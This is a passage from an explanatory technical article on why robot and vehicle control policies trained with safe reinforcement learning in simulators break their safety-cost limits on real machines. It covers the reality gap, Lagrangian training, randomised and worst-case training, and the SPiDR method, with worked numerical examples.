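# Safety violations when simulation-trained control policies are deployed, and adjusting their risk by inferring the environment

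## Policies, cost limits and simulators

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error rather than from hand-written rules for every situation. Engineers let a program act, score the results and adjust the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For cars, drones and legged robots, most of the trials take place in a simulator because a real machine would crash too often during training. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, for harm, and limits how much harm the controller may cause. A controller that keeps to that limit in the simulator can still break it on the real machine, whose brakes, tyres and weight differ from the simulated ones. Researchers study why the limit fails, whether a controller can infer the real machine's properties from recent experience, and how cautiously it should act while those properties are still uncertain.

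### A car in a platoon

This section uses one example, a line of cars that Han and Feng (2026) use as a test task in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*. The first car follows speed traces from the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard driving cycles. The second represents a human driver and follows a car-following model, a formula for how people adjust their speed to the car in front. The third car is automated, and all the cars behind it represent human drivers using the same formula. When the lead car slows and speeds up, the disturbance tends to grow as it travels back along the line, which wastes fuel and makes rear-end collisions more likely. The automated car should damp these waves without getting dangerously close to other cars.

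The car's controller reads nine numbers every 50 milliseconds: the car's own speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the same three for the car ahead, the gap to that car, and the speed and distance of the car behind. Together they are the *state*. The *action* is a number u from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The *policy*, π, is the learned rule that maps the state to the action, and here it is a small neural network. The record of one step (state, action, next state, reward, cost) is a *transition*, and a whole run of transitions is an *episode*.

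The *reward* rises with the square of the car's speed, up to the speed limit. Acceleration and jerk reduce it, and so does driving faster than the car ahead when the gap is short. The *cost* is the inverse of the time to collision, that is, closing speed divided by gap. If the automated car travels at 25 metres per second, the car ahead at 20, and the gap is 25 metres, the cost of that step is 5/25 = 0.2, which corresponds to a collision in five seconds if neither car changes speed. Han and Feng apply the same calculation to the car behind and take the larger figure, so braking hard can also raise the cost. If the car behind is eight metres back and travelling at 27 metres per second, its figure is 2/8 = 0.25, and the cost of the step rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

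Rewards add up over time, usually with later ones counting for less. The *discounted return* is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a handy reading of γ as a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so that γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second looks roughly two seconds ahead. At the platoon's shorter step the same γ would cover one second, and γ = 0.99 about five. Traffic and starting conditions vary from one episode to the next, so what matters is the expected return, J_r(π). The same sum with costs in place of rewards gives the expected cost, J_c(π).

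A *critic* is a network that estimates these future totals for a given state and action. Training uses it to evaluate individual actions, because the consequences of an action such as touching the brake unfold over the following seconds. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. Safe reinforcement learning normally uses one critic for reward and another for cost.

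### The limit applies to an average

Engineers could simply subtract the cost from the reward with some fixed weight, but somebody would then have to guess the weight. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Altman's 1999 book of that name made the standard formalism, keeps the two apart. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function, the discount factor and a cost limit d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The problem is then

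maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Han and Feng set d = 20 for the platoon. Without discounting, a hundred steps at a cost of 0.2 each add up to 20, so the limit allows about five seconds on a course that would end in a collision five seconds later.

J_c is an expectation, so it can be low even when some episodes are very bad. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which meets a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also average the cost over the worst tenth of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

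Their measurements show that the mean cost and the worst-tenth average can differ widely. On a simulated navigation task with a limit of 25, policies from constrained policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. Across the five algorithms and three tasks first examined, the worst-tenth average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of that range comes from policies whose mean cost already exceeded the limit, so the constrained policy optimisation result is the only clear case there of policies that were safe on average but not in the worst tenth. Those policies also did little of the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

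Even the average is known only approximately. An exact expectation would take infinitely many runs, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so experimenters average a finite number. In the implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the critics also learn from discounted totals, while the evaluation adds up the costs undiscounted. A published cost of 18 under a limit of 20 thus means that the test episodes averaged 18, and some of them may have gone well past 20.

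### Putting a price on cost

Most of the methods in this field handle the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ ≥ 0 that works as a price per unit of cost. Training maximises

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

over policies, and adjusts λ at the same time. The simplest rule, which appears in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), is

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_c(π) − d))

with a small step size β. The price goes up while the policy is over the limit and comes down while it is under.

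Suppose the platoon car could drive in just two ways. The brisk style earns a reward of 440 at a cost of 30, and the careful style earns 430 at a cost of 18. The cost limit is 20 and λ starts at 0.5. Brisk driving then scores 440 − 0.5 × 10 = 435 and careful driving scores 430 + 0.5 × 2 = 431, so training favours the brisk style, which exceeds the limit. With β = 0.05, the update gives λ = 0.5 + 0.05 × (30 − 20) = 1.0. Brisk driving now scores 430 and careful driving 432, so training favours the careful style.

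The preference for careful driving does not last. Careful driving is two units under the limit, so each further update lowers λ by 0.1. After two updates λ is 0.8, brisk driving leads again by 432 to 431.6, and the car goes back over the limit. Real policies change gradually instead of jumping between two styles, but the same cycle appears in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute it to the update rule. Because λ is a running sum of past violations, it lags behind a changing policy, and the cost overshoots and swings around d. A common remedy is to adjust λ with a PID controller, a method from control engineering that responds to the present violation, the accumulated violation and the latest change in the violation. Han and Feng train with an update of this type. Zhang and colleagues find that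 it still depends heavily on hand-tuned settings. By adding a running estimate of the disturbance, they cut the rate of violations during training by up to 74% on simulated benchmarks.

None of these rules guarantees that a policy will meet the cost limit. Tetteh and Fleming note that when neural networks represent the policy and the critics, optimising with the multiplier may or may not end with J_c below d. In the platoon task, one of Han and Feng's comparison policies finished training with an average cost of 21.03, slightly above the limit of 20, before any change was made to the car.

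### Why the training happens in a simulator

A policy learns what is dangerous largely by doing it. In a simulator, collisions are harmless and training is fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on safe transfer from simulation to real robots, reports running five million simulated training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At the platoon's step length, that would be about 69 hours of continuous driving. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated experiments, unlike physical ones, can be repeated exactly.

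The price of all this is that a simulator only approximates the machine. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment in dynamics, sensing, actuation or system design. One part of it is easy to write down as numbers. Any simulated car needs a mass, a tyre friction, a braking force and so on, and Aljalbout and colleagues observe that such quantities are hard to measure precisely and can drift over time. Collected in a list, they are the *environment parameters*, ξ. Each value of ξ defines its own CMDP, with its own expected reward J_r(π | ξ) and expected cost J_c(π | ξ). The real machine has some fixed value ξ*, which nobody knows during training, and the actual goal is

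maximise J_r(π | ξ*) subject to J_c(π | ξ*) ≤ d

with a policy that has only ever met other values of ξ.

For the platoon, Han and Feng vary six parameters. The figures below are multipliers on default values such as a mass of 1,000 kilograms and a braking force of 18,000 newtons.

| Parameter | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle mass | 0.9–1.1 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Air drag | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Drive torque | 1.5–2.0 | 1.5–2.5 |
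| Brake torque | 0.5–1.0 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Engine inertia | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Tyre friction | 0.5–1.0 | 0.3–0.8 |

Brake strength stands out because its training and test ranges meet only at 0.5. Ignoring air drag, a car of default mass with the weakest brakes in training slows by 9 metres per second every second and stops from 25 metres per second in about 35 metres. With the weakest brakes in the test, it needs about 87 metres. None of the nine numbers in the state gives the strength of the brakes, so the policy's input doesn't distinguish the two cars until one of them has to slow down.

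### Training environments, sim-to-sim tests and hardware tests

The *training environments* are the simulated worlds in which the policy learns. Han and Feng use 2,048 of them. A good score in these environments shows that the policy has learned what it was trained to do, but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a different machine.

In a *sim-to-sim test*, a second, altered simulator stands in for the real world. Han and Feng run their finished policies in 64 new environments, ten times each with different random seeds. They call this stage "deployment", but the platoon's cars are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, both before and after the change. Such a test is inexpensive and can include crashes, and the experimenter can compare the true ξ with what the policy inferred. However, it includes only the differences somebody thought to put in, and how demanding it is depends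 on them. In the platoon, the parameters change but the equations of motion stay the same. In one of the sim-to-sim tests by As and colleagues, on a model race car, the training simulator leaves out physical effects that the test simulator includes.

A *hardware test* runs the policy on a physical machine. As and colleagues trained policies purely in simulation, then ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Policies from ordinary randomised training met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on both machines. Five or ten trials give only a rough estimate of the average cost and are too few to reliably measure the average over the worst tenth of runs, but they include physical effects that the simulator's designers left out.

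Some projects test a method in simulation and then on real vehicles. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) starts with a controlled sim-to-sim comparison, then moves the same method to a full-size autonomous race car on an oval track, beginning with 11 minutes of real driving data. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) worked on a task similar to the platoon task. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describes traffic-smoothing controllers that moved from simulation to a highway test with 100 automated vehicles. Han and Feng's method has not had a comparable real-world test.

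Simulated results can still be evidence about a real machine if somebody checks the simulator against it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a procedure that uses a few paired real and simulated trials to measure the simulator's bias, then corrects a much larger batch of simulated trials for it. This reduces the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%. The correction holds only for the policies and conditions in the paired trials, so a new policy or a new condition, such as a wet road, requires new paired trials.

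Attempts to keep J_c(π | ξ*) below d often use three further ideas. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy across many simulated environments whose ξ is drawn at random, and pessimistic versions add a safety margin to the cost. A *latent context*, z, is a short vector (five numbers in the platoon) that stands for the ξ the policy cannot observe. A network called a context encoder infers z from recent transitions. The *risk level*, η, sets how much of the predicted range of costs the policy ignores when it judges an action. At η = 0 the policy considers the average cost, and as η rises towards 1 it considers only the worst outcomes.

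## Why a policy that is safe in simulation breaks its limits on a real machine

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop on a road where the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, and about 68 metres where μ is 0.3. Both distances come from the formula v²/(2μg), with g = 9.81 m/s², assuming that only the tyres' grip limits braking. A policy trained in a simulator with μ = 0.8 might learn to start braking 30 metres from a stationary obstacle. In the simulator, the car stops with more than four metres to spare. On the slippery road, the policy gives the same command at the same distance, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

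The same error in μ does more harm on a slippery road and at high speed. If the simulator's value is 0.1 too high, the car needs less than four extra metres to stop when the real value is 0.7, but 17 when it is 0.3. At 2 metres per second, the car stops within 25 centimetres at 0.8 and 68 centimetres at 0.3, so a policy that drives that slowly and brakes at 30 metres is safe on either road.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

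The slow policy and the fast one face the same mismatch between simulator and road, but only the fast one crashes. Aljalbout and colleagues use two definitions to keep the mismatch apart from its consequences. The reality gap compares the two environments. For dynamics it is

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here T gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, D measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and E averages over the states and actions that occur in reality. A second formula of the same shape compares the sensor readings. The *performance gap* compares the results of one policy π in the two environments:

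G_perf(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected return. A simulator can therefore be quite wrong and still produce a policy that transfers well, provided the policy is insensitive to the errors. Some simulators give different outcomes when the same test runs twice, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) treats as a nuisance in measuring the gap and not as part of it.

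Because G_perf uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether a policy performed better in simulation or in reality. In the robot-arm experiments of *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), success rates were often lower in simulation, because the simulator varied its conditions so widely that the task became harder than the real one. This performance gap is harmless. Several competing methods in the same experiments did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably.

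For a cost limit the direction is what matters. Write the *cost gap* as

Δ_c(π) = J_c,real(π) − J_c,sim(π)

The policy meets the limit d on the real machine only if

Δ_c(π) ≤ d − J_c,sim(π)

The right-hand side is the *slack*, the part of the limit the policy left unused in simulation. If the limit is 10 and the simulated cost is 7, the policy stays within the limit as long as the real machine adds no more than 3 to the cost. If the simulated cost is 9.8, the margin is only 0.2. Simulator errors tend to widen the cost gap, and training tends to use up the slack.

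### Where the errors come from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Dynamics covers how the machine and its surroundings move. Some dynamics errors are wrong parameter values, like the friction above. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mass in the official model file of the Unitree H1, a walking humanoid, differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of its weight. A robot heavier than its model needs more torque for every step, so this kind of error tends to cause torque limit violations and falls.

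Contact is harder to simulate accurately because the model's structure is wrong as well as its parameter values. Real materials deform, stick and slip, while simulators usually replace them with contact points, simplified friction and springs. The typical violation is excessive force. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that moves people and objects, for example from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, and some policies pushed hard against it to help with the placement, which would have tipped a real chair. *Into My Arms* removed this behaviour by enlarging the chair's collision shape in the simulator, so that the robot learned to stay clear of it. In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), a project on robot hands, a policy transferred directly from simulation drove a real hand's coupler into the table, and the coupler disengaged.

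Simulators rarely model batteries. Motor torque depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and as the battery ages. A legged robot that has to catch itself quickly may therefore get less torque than it had in training, and fall. According to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), the usual simplified motor models are acceptable at low and moderate speeds, but at sustained high speed, electrical effects inside the motor also reduce the available voltage and shrink the range of torques the motor can deliver.

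Wear changes the machine after testing ends. In *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026), a small four-legged robot built for learning experiments wore holes in its feet. Its walking also ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction. A robot that stayed within its limit when new could start to slip weeks later while running the same policy.

People are the least predictable part of the dynamics. Simulated humans mostly follow fixed motion patterns with simple reactions, and a policy can come to depend on those patterns. The platoon car trains among drivers who all obey one car-following formula. If it learns that the driver behind always brakes on time, it can brake hard with little penalty in simulation, but on a real road a distracted driver would run into it. Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Software Engineering for Robotics*, note that models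 of human motion and intention exist, but that nobody has yet worked out how to combine them for robot developers.

Sensing errors cause a different kind of violation, in which the machine gets closer to an obstacle or a fall than its readings indicate. Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to each reading. Real noise varies with temperature, lighting, surfaces and motion, and one bad reading tends to follow another, so the errors do not average out over a few steps. Noise can also destabilise a machine directly. In *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, stiff ankle control combined with noisy sensors made the robot unstable when its foot touched the ground. The remedy was to make the ankles less stiff so that they reacted less to each reading.

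A policy's command passes through the manufacturer's control software, power electronics, motors and gears before the machine moves. In most simulators, the motor delivers the requested torque at once. Real motors lag, have dead zones and cut off at current limits. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels two metres further before it starts to brake if the response is delayed by a tenth of a second. In the wheelchair project, the simulator used an ideal torque law, while the physical robot ran a controller whose exact equation the team did not know. The torques differed substantially even for the same movement. Such actuation errors usually cause overshoot, oscillation and commands beyond the rated torque.

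System design covers everything around the robot that the simulator leaves out, such as lost data packets, different control frequencies and emergency stops. Safety mechanisms are included because a policy that never encountered one in training has not learned how to respond when it triggers. When Muraccioli and colleagues started a robot arm from the manufacturer's default pose instead of the one used in training, the policy moved a joint past its limit and the hardware shut itself down. A shutdown is safe for an arm on a bench, but a walking robot that loses power mid-stride falls over.

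### How training and feedback enlarge small errors

A simulator error does harm only if the policy encounters it. Reinforcement learning makes this likely because it searches for whatever scores well. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as *simulator exploitation*, where the optimiser finds tiny inaccuracies in the simulator's physics or rules and uses them to reach an artificially high score.

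Selection alone can cause a policy that is safe in simulation to break its limit on a real machine. For example, many candidate policies might all have a safety cost of 12 on the real machine, where the limit is 10. If the simulator overestimates the cost of half of them by 3 and underestimates the other half by 3, their costs appear to be 15 or 9. Training rejects the first group and keeps the second, whose policies look safe only because the simulator underestimates their cost.

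Lupu and colleagues found that some early policies for their four-legged robot earned high rewards in simulation by jittering the feet very fast, which the physical robot could not reproduce. They also trained 2,304 policies in the simulator and picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All ten walked in the right direction on the real robot, so the simulator was good enough to produce walking. But the fastest policy in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the real robot, so choosing it would have meant passing over five faster ones.

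The same thing can happen with penalties. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, suggests that anything a simulator cannot penalise is "free reward" to an unconstrained policy. This is an interpretation, since the team restricted its policy to a few swimming parameters and never ran an unrestricted one on the fish. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives it more support. Singh used a 200-second walking recording of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to train neural networks to predict its motion, and then trained policies inside those networks. The recording contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of the episodes inside the networks ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when Singh ran them in a conventional physics simulator.

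This was an extreme sim-to-sim test, with little data and, as Singh acknowledges, no penalty for straying into situations absent from the networks' training data. The policies' states and commands lay about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that walks properly. This matters for safety limits because a simulator trained on data without failures will predict few violations for policies that fail all the time.

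Feedback adds a second amplifier. Each action changes the next state, so an error in one step becomes part of the starting point for the following one. Suppose a mismatch adds one centimetre of position error at every 50-millisecond step, and the control loop multiplies the error already there by a factor a. After n steps the error in centimetres is

(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

If a = 0.9, the policy corrects a tenth of the error at each step, and the accumulated error never exceeds 10 centimetres. If a = 1.05, the error grows to 33 centimetres after one second and about 3.5 metres after three, even though the mismatch per step is the same. A loop that damps errors in simulation can amplify them on a machine that responds later than the simulated one, because the situation has already changed by the time each correction arrives.

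Checks that look only one step ahead miss this growth in error. Singh compared learned simulators trained to predict a single step with ones trained on longer sequences. The single-step networks were more accurate over one step, but after two seconds of running on their own predictions, their error was 2.6 times as large as that of the networks trained on longer sequences.

The third amplifier is the optimisation itself, which leaves little or no slack. Driving faster or closer usually earns more reward but incurs more cost, so the best policy under a limit tends to sit right at the limit. The Lagrange multiplier pushes it there, because the penalty on cost falls whenever the policy's cost is below d. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which tests its method in three simulated transfers, deliberately sets each cost limit where the constraint binds, meaning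 that a looser limit would allow more reward. It shows that the slack guaranteed after transfer shrinks when the reality gap is larger or the margin in simulation is smaller. Han and Feng prove a similar result for policies that infer their environment. Their upper bound on the deployed cost is d plus a term proportional to the error in the inferred context, so any error raises the bound above the limit.

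Training in several environments does not restore the margin if the limit applies to their average. For example, with ten simulated environments and a limit of 10, a policy might have a cost of 6 in nine environments and 40 in the tenth, perhaps the one with slippery roads. The average is (9 × 6 + 40)/10 = 9.4, so the policy passes. Training could even raise the average by another 0.6 to gain more reward. If training lowers the cost in the nine easy environments to 5, the cost in the tenth can rise to 55 before the average reaches 10.

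Averaging over environments hides a more serious problem than averaging over episodes, because a real car's environment parameters do not change at random from run to run. If its brakes and tyres match those of the tenth environment, its expected cost is 40 on every run, four times the limit.

### Failures measured after transfer

Direct comparisons between simulation and hardware are rarer than simulated benchmarks, but a few recent ones report safety as well as success. Muraccioli and colleagues trained a walking policy for the H1 humanoid with a safe reinforcement learning method that ends training episodes at random when the robot breaks a limit. They then counted violations in simulation and on the robot, in runs of about a minute. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained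 a wheeled robot to reach a goal among obstacles while limiting its average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, then tested it in 500 physical trials. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran a small self-driving car and its simulated copy on the same indoor track. The car used a conventional modular control system, not one trained with reinforcement learning.

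| Test | Measure | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (Muraccioli and colleagues) | Torque violations per second | 3.14 | 8.97 |
| | Joint-speed violations per second | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| | Joint-position violations per second | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Wheeled robot (He and colleagues) | Trials ending in collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| | Trials reaching the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Small car (Lambertenghi and colleagues) | Failed runs with an obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

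The humanoid's policy broke its torque limits three times per second in simulation, and that rate almost tripled on the real robot. Torque was one of the limits in its training, and the team had already corrected most of the error in the robot's mass, so the increase comes from the error that remained. Joint-speed violations also rose, but that is weaker evidence about the training method because the policy was not trained to limit joint speed. The comparison covers only one policy on one robot, but it uses the same policy and counts the same events in simulation and on the real machine.

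In the larger sample, from He and colleagues, the policy collided in 8 per cent of 500 trials, or about 40 times. That is almost five times the simulated rate, even though the policy was trained specifically to avoid bad outcomes in the tail. They attribute the difference to sensor noise and actuation delays. The robot also changed, from a simulated TurtleBot3 to a physical Clearpath Jackal, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

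Their second safety measure did not reflect the rise in collisions. For each state along a route, He and colleagues computed the range of actions that the policy could produce if its readings were slightly off. They then checked nine actions from that range for collisions over the next control interval. The share of states that passed was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% on the real robot. The check uses an idealised model of the robot's motion and covers only one interval, so it largely leaves out delays in the real motors and errors that build up over several steps. This probably explains why the share barely changed even though collisions rose so much.

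The small car crashed twice and left the road twice. Lambertenghi and colleagues traced these failures to the car's perception by giving the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles instead. With that change, the car completed all eight real runs. The fault had not appeared in simulation because the simulator supplied perfect depth readings. The simulator also underestimated the braking distance by about 12%, but that is two centimetres in eighteen, less than the variation between runs, and braking evidently did not cause the crashes.

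A simulator can also overestimate failures. On the same bend, a second driving system, a neural network that steers directly from camera images, failed all five simulated runs but completed all five real ones. In another room, it failed all three real runs and none of the simulated ones. Le Goues and colleagues describe the same pattern in robotics generally, where faults turn up in the field after extensive simulation, and faults found in simulation often never occur in the field. They describe field testing as still the gold standard.

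### Why reward can hold up while the limit breaks

Reward and cost are different sums over the same run, so a transfer error can change one without much affecting the other. In the wheeled robot's training, for example, the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot is less than half a metre from an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a small steering error moves the robot's path along a wall from 55 centimetres away to 45. The robot covers the same distance in the same time and earns practically the same reward, but its total cost over a hundred steps along the wall rises from 0 to 100.

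Similarly, a few more occurrences of a rare event can raise its rate by a large percentage. In the trials by He and colleagues, the share of runs that reached the goal fell by about a twelfth, which many engineers would accept as a normal loss in transfer. Collisions in the same runs increased nearly fivefold, because they were so rare to begin with that this took only a few dozen more.

In navigation, a collision ends the run, so the policy also loses reward. A policy can break many other limits without losing reward. A humanoid can exceed its torque limit several times a second and keep walking while its motors overheat or its gears wear out. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compares two methods for teaching a humanoid to stand up after a fall. Both succeeded about equally often in simulation, but one moved so unstably and scored so poorly on torque and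 joint limits that the team judged it unsafe to run on the robot.

A robot can also earn little reward while staying well within its cost limit, for example because its emergency stop triggers early or its motors are too weak to reach a dangerous speed. Measuring success rates and returns on the machine therefore does not replace measuring the cost itself.

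## Randomised and pessimistic training before deployment

An engineer who does not know how slippery the road will be can train the policy on many simulated roads, or make it drive more carefully than the simulator requires. The engineer makes either choice before deployment, and the policy is then equally cautious on every machine it controls.

### Averaging over random simulators

Domain randomisation begins with a probability distribution μ over the environment parameters ξ. For the platoon car, μ might draw each parameter uniformly from its training range. Training then runs in N simulators side by side, each with its own draw of ξ, and looks for the policy that solves

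maximise (1/N) Σᵢ J_r(π | ξᵢ) subject to (1/N) Σᵢ J_c(π | ξᵢ) ≤ d

A policy that must work with both strong and weak brakes cannot rely on one exact braking distance, so it tends to learn behaviour that tolerates some error in the simulator. Randomisation is also easy to adopt because the rest of the training program stays the same.

Much depends on μ. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend first making the simulator as accurate as possible, for example by fitting its masses and delays to measurements, so that the training method has to handle only the remaining gap. Engineers usually set μ from their knowledge of the machine. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees For Offline Domain Randomization*, point out that this ignores any existing recordings from the real system, and they fit μ to those recordings before training. Ren, Wang and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real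 Robot Learning*, note that a training episode normally contains a single draw of ξ, so the policy is trained on one version of the physics at a time. In a study of robotic catching, they simulate a set of randomised copies at once, which represents the uncertainty about the physics more fully.

The constraint limits only the average cost under μ, so it allows the policy from the earlier example, which has a cost of 6 in nine environments and 40 in the tenth. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes limiting only the average as a risk-neutral attitude.

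Averaging is not the only problem. As and colleagues construct a case in which domain randomisation breaks the limit however small the simulators' errors are. A machine chooses once between two actions and then stays for good in one of two states. In the first state, every step earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. In the other, both are 0. With an error of 0.05 in the simulators, the chances of ending up in the costly state are:

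| | Simulators | Real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Action B | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With γ = 0.9, a machine in the costly state accumulates a discounted cost of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. If the limit is 4.95, action A just meets it in simulation (9 × 0.55 = 4.95), and training picks A because it earns more reward. On the real machine, A's cost is 9 × 0.60 = 5.4, which exceeds the limit, while action B would have met it. Drawing more simulators does not help because they all share the same error, and any smaller error would cause the same violation at some other limit.

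Widening the range of ξ does not reliably help either. On a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator. The training simulator left out the forces between tyre and road, and varying the throttle parameter cannot reproduce them.

### Training against the worst case

Robust training replaces the averages with the worst environment in a set Ξ of possible ones:

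maximise min J_r(π | ξ) subject to max J_c(π | ξ) ≤ d

where the minimum and the maximum both run over every ξ in Ξ. This problem is a *robust CMDP*. The policy with costs of 6 and 40 now counts as having a cost of 40, and fails. If the real machine belongs to Ξ and training solves the problem exactly, the limit holds on the real machine too.

Solving the worst-case problem is difficult because every candidate policy needs its own search for the worst environment. Researchers approximate this search using many simulated environments or an adversary, a second network that learns to disturb the robot during training. The environment that gives the lowest reward can also differ from the one that causes the most safety violations. For example, a car may earn the least reward when its engine is weak but crash most often when its brakes are weak.

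The resulting policy can be far too cautious because robust training guards against the worst case, however unlikely it is. If the platoon's six parameters vary independently and uniformly, the chance that all six fall in the most dangerous tenth of their ranges is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but robust training must still keep the cost within the limit for such a car. Many methods add further caution by assuming *rectangularity*, which lets the adversary choose new dynamics for each state and action. The simulated car could then be heavy while it brakes and light a moment later, although a real car's mass doesn't change in this way.

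Queeney and Benosman look for a middle way with risk-averse model uncertainty (RAMU). They keep the rectangularity assumption but replace the worst case with a risk measure ρ, such as CVaR, over a distribution of possible dynamics. The cost critic Q_c learns to predict

c(s, a) + γ ρ( E[Q_c(s′, a′)] )

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The inner average E covers chance within one model of the dynamics, and ρ summarises the results across models. For example, five equally likely models might give expected future costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. With a present cost of 1 and γ = 0.9, the critic's target depends on the summary as follows:

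| Summary across the five models | Future cost | Critic's target |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 4.6 |
| Average of the worst two (CVaR, α = 0.4) | 6 | 6.4 |
| Worst model | 8 | 8.2 |

Queeney and Benosman prove that their problem is equivalent to planning for the worst *reweighting* of the models. In the example, CVaR allows each model's weight to rise from 0.2 to at most 0.5, and the worst reweighting puts 0.5 on each of the two models with the highest costs. RAMU therefore needs no adversary, and it collects its data in a single training environment. As and colleagues count RAMU among the methods without a formal safety guarantee, and the equivalence covers only reweightings of the included models.

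*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU, which uses a less pessimistic notion of the worst case, with a method that guards against the worst dynamics themselves. In simulation, RAMU earned slightly more reward but was safe in 80% of the test environments, compared with 87% for the worst-case method.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

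As and colleagues keep domain randomisation and put the pessimism into the cost. Their method, SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), starts from an upper bound on the cost that a policy will have on the real machine:

J_c,real(π) ≤ E[J_c(π | ξ)] + (γL/(1 − γ)) · E[W(s, a)]

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which ordinary domain randomisation already limits. In the second term, W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which is the average distance the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. If the simulated car always ends a step 10 centimetres ahead of the real one and is otherwise identical, W is 10 centimetres. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. The factor γ/(1 − γ) adds up the effect of errors at all later steps.

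With γ = 0.95, L = 2 per metre and an average mismatch of one centimetre, the second term is 19 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.38. If the policy has a slack of 0.2, the bound cannot show that it is safe. With γ = 0.99, the same mismatch makes the term 1.98.

The average of W runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. A policy can therefore lower the bound by staying where the simulator is accurate. To encourage this, SPiDR charges for the mismatch at every step, as part of a penalised cost:

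c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + K · max W(s, a)

The maximum is over the simulated environments, and K is a constant that depends on γ and L. By the safety theorem, if a policy's expected penalised cost in simulation is at most d, its expected cost on the real machine is also at most d. But computing W requires next states from the real machine, and the engineers want the policy to be safe before they have any.

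### Disagreement as a stand-in for the mismatch

SPiDR gets around this by comparing simulators with one another. It gives the same state and action to n simulators with different values of ξ, takes the variance of each component of their predicted next states, and adds up the variances:

v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ)

Where a small change in ξ moves the next state a long way, an error in the simulator probably matters as well.

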